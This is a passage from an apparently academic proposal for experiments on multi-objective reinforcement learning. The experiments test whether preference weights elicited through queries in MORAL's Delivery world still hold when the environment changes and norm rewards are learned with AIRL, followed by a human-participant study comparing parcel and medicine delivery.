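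None of these studies tests whether weights that people set through queries in one task still work in another when the norm rewards are learned from demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues set and tested MORAL's weights in the same environments. CRED applies its weights in new environments but uses known features, and Teoh and colleagues used known rewards and no queries in their tests.

MORAL's Delivery world would be a good place to test this. Researchers could set the weights in the original world, then change one thing at a time. A version with more packages per shift would change only the options, while one with new walls or slippery floors would also test the learned rewards. Half of the agents would use hand-written norm rewards throughout, and the other half would use rewards AIRL learned in the original world. Researchers would retrain every agent after the change so that failures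 of an old policy did not affect the result.

| Norm rewards | Weights in the new world | What poor results would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Kept | The weights do not carry over |
| Hand-written | Set again by new queries | A weighted sum or the training is inadequate |
| Learned | Kept | The weights, the rewards or both have failed |
| Learned | Set again by new queries | New weights cannot repair the learned rewards |

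The scripted respondents should include one with a fixed rate of exchange and one who wants a minimum number of people helped. With hand-written rewards, the first should lose almost nothing when the agent keeps its weights, while the second should lose a lot. If the first does badly only with learned rewards, and new queries don't help, the problem is in AIRL. The normalising constants should stay fixed in the main test, and a separate group of agents could show how much recalculating them matters. Each condition would need several AIRL runs because reward scale varies between runs on the same recordings.

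The study would then need human participants instead of scripts, because a script's priorities change only if someone programs them to. Participants could compare the same pairs of shifts twice, once with the robot delivering parcels and once with it delivering medicine. The study should also repeat some parcel questions to measure how often people change their answers to the same question. If they change their answers much more often between parcels and medicine than between identical questions, their priorities depend on the job, and the robot's designers should ask about each job separately.
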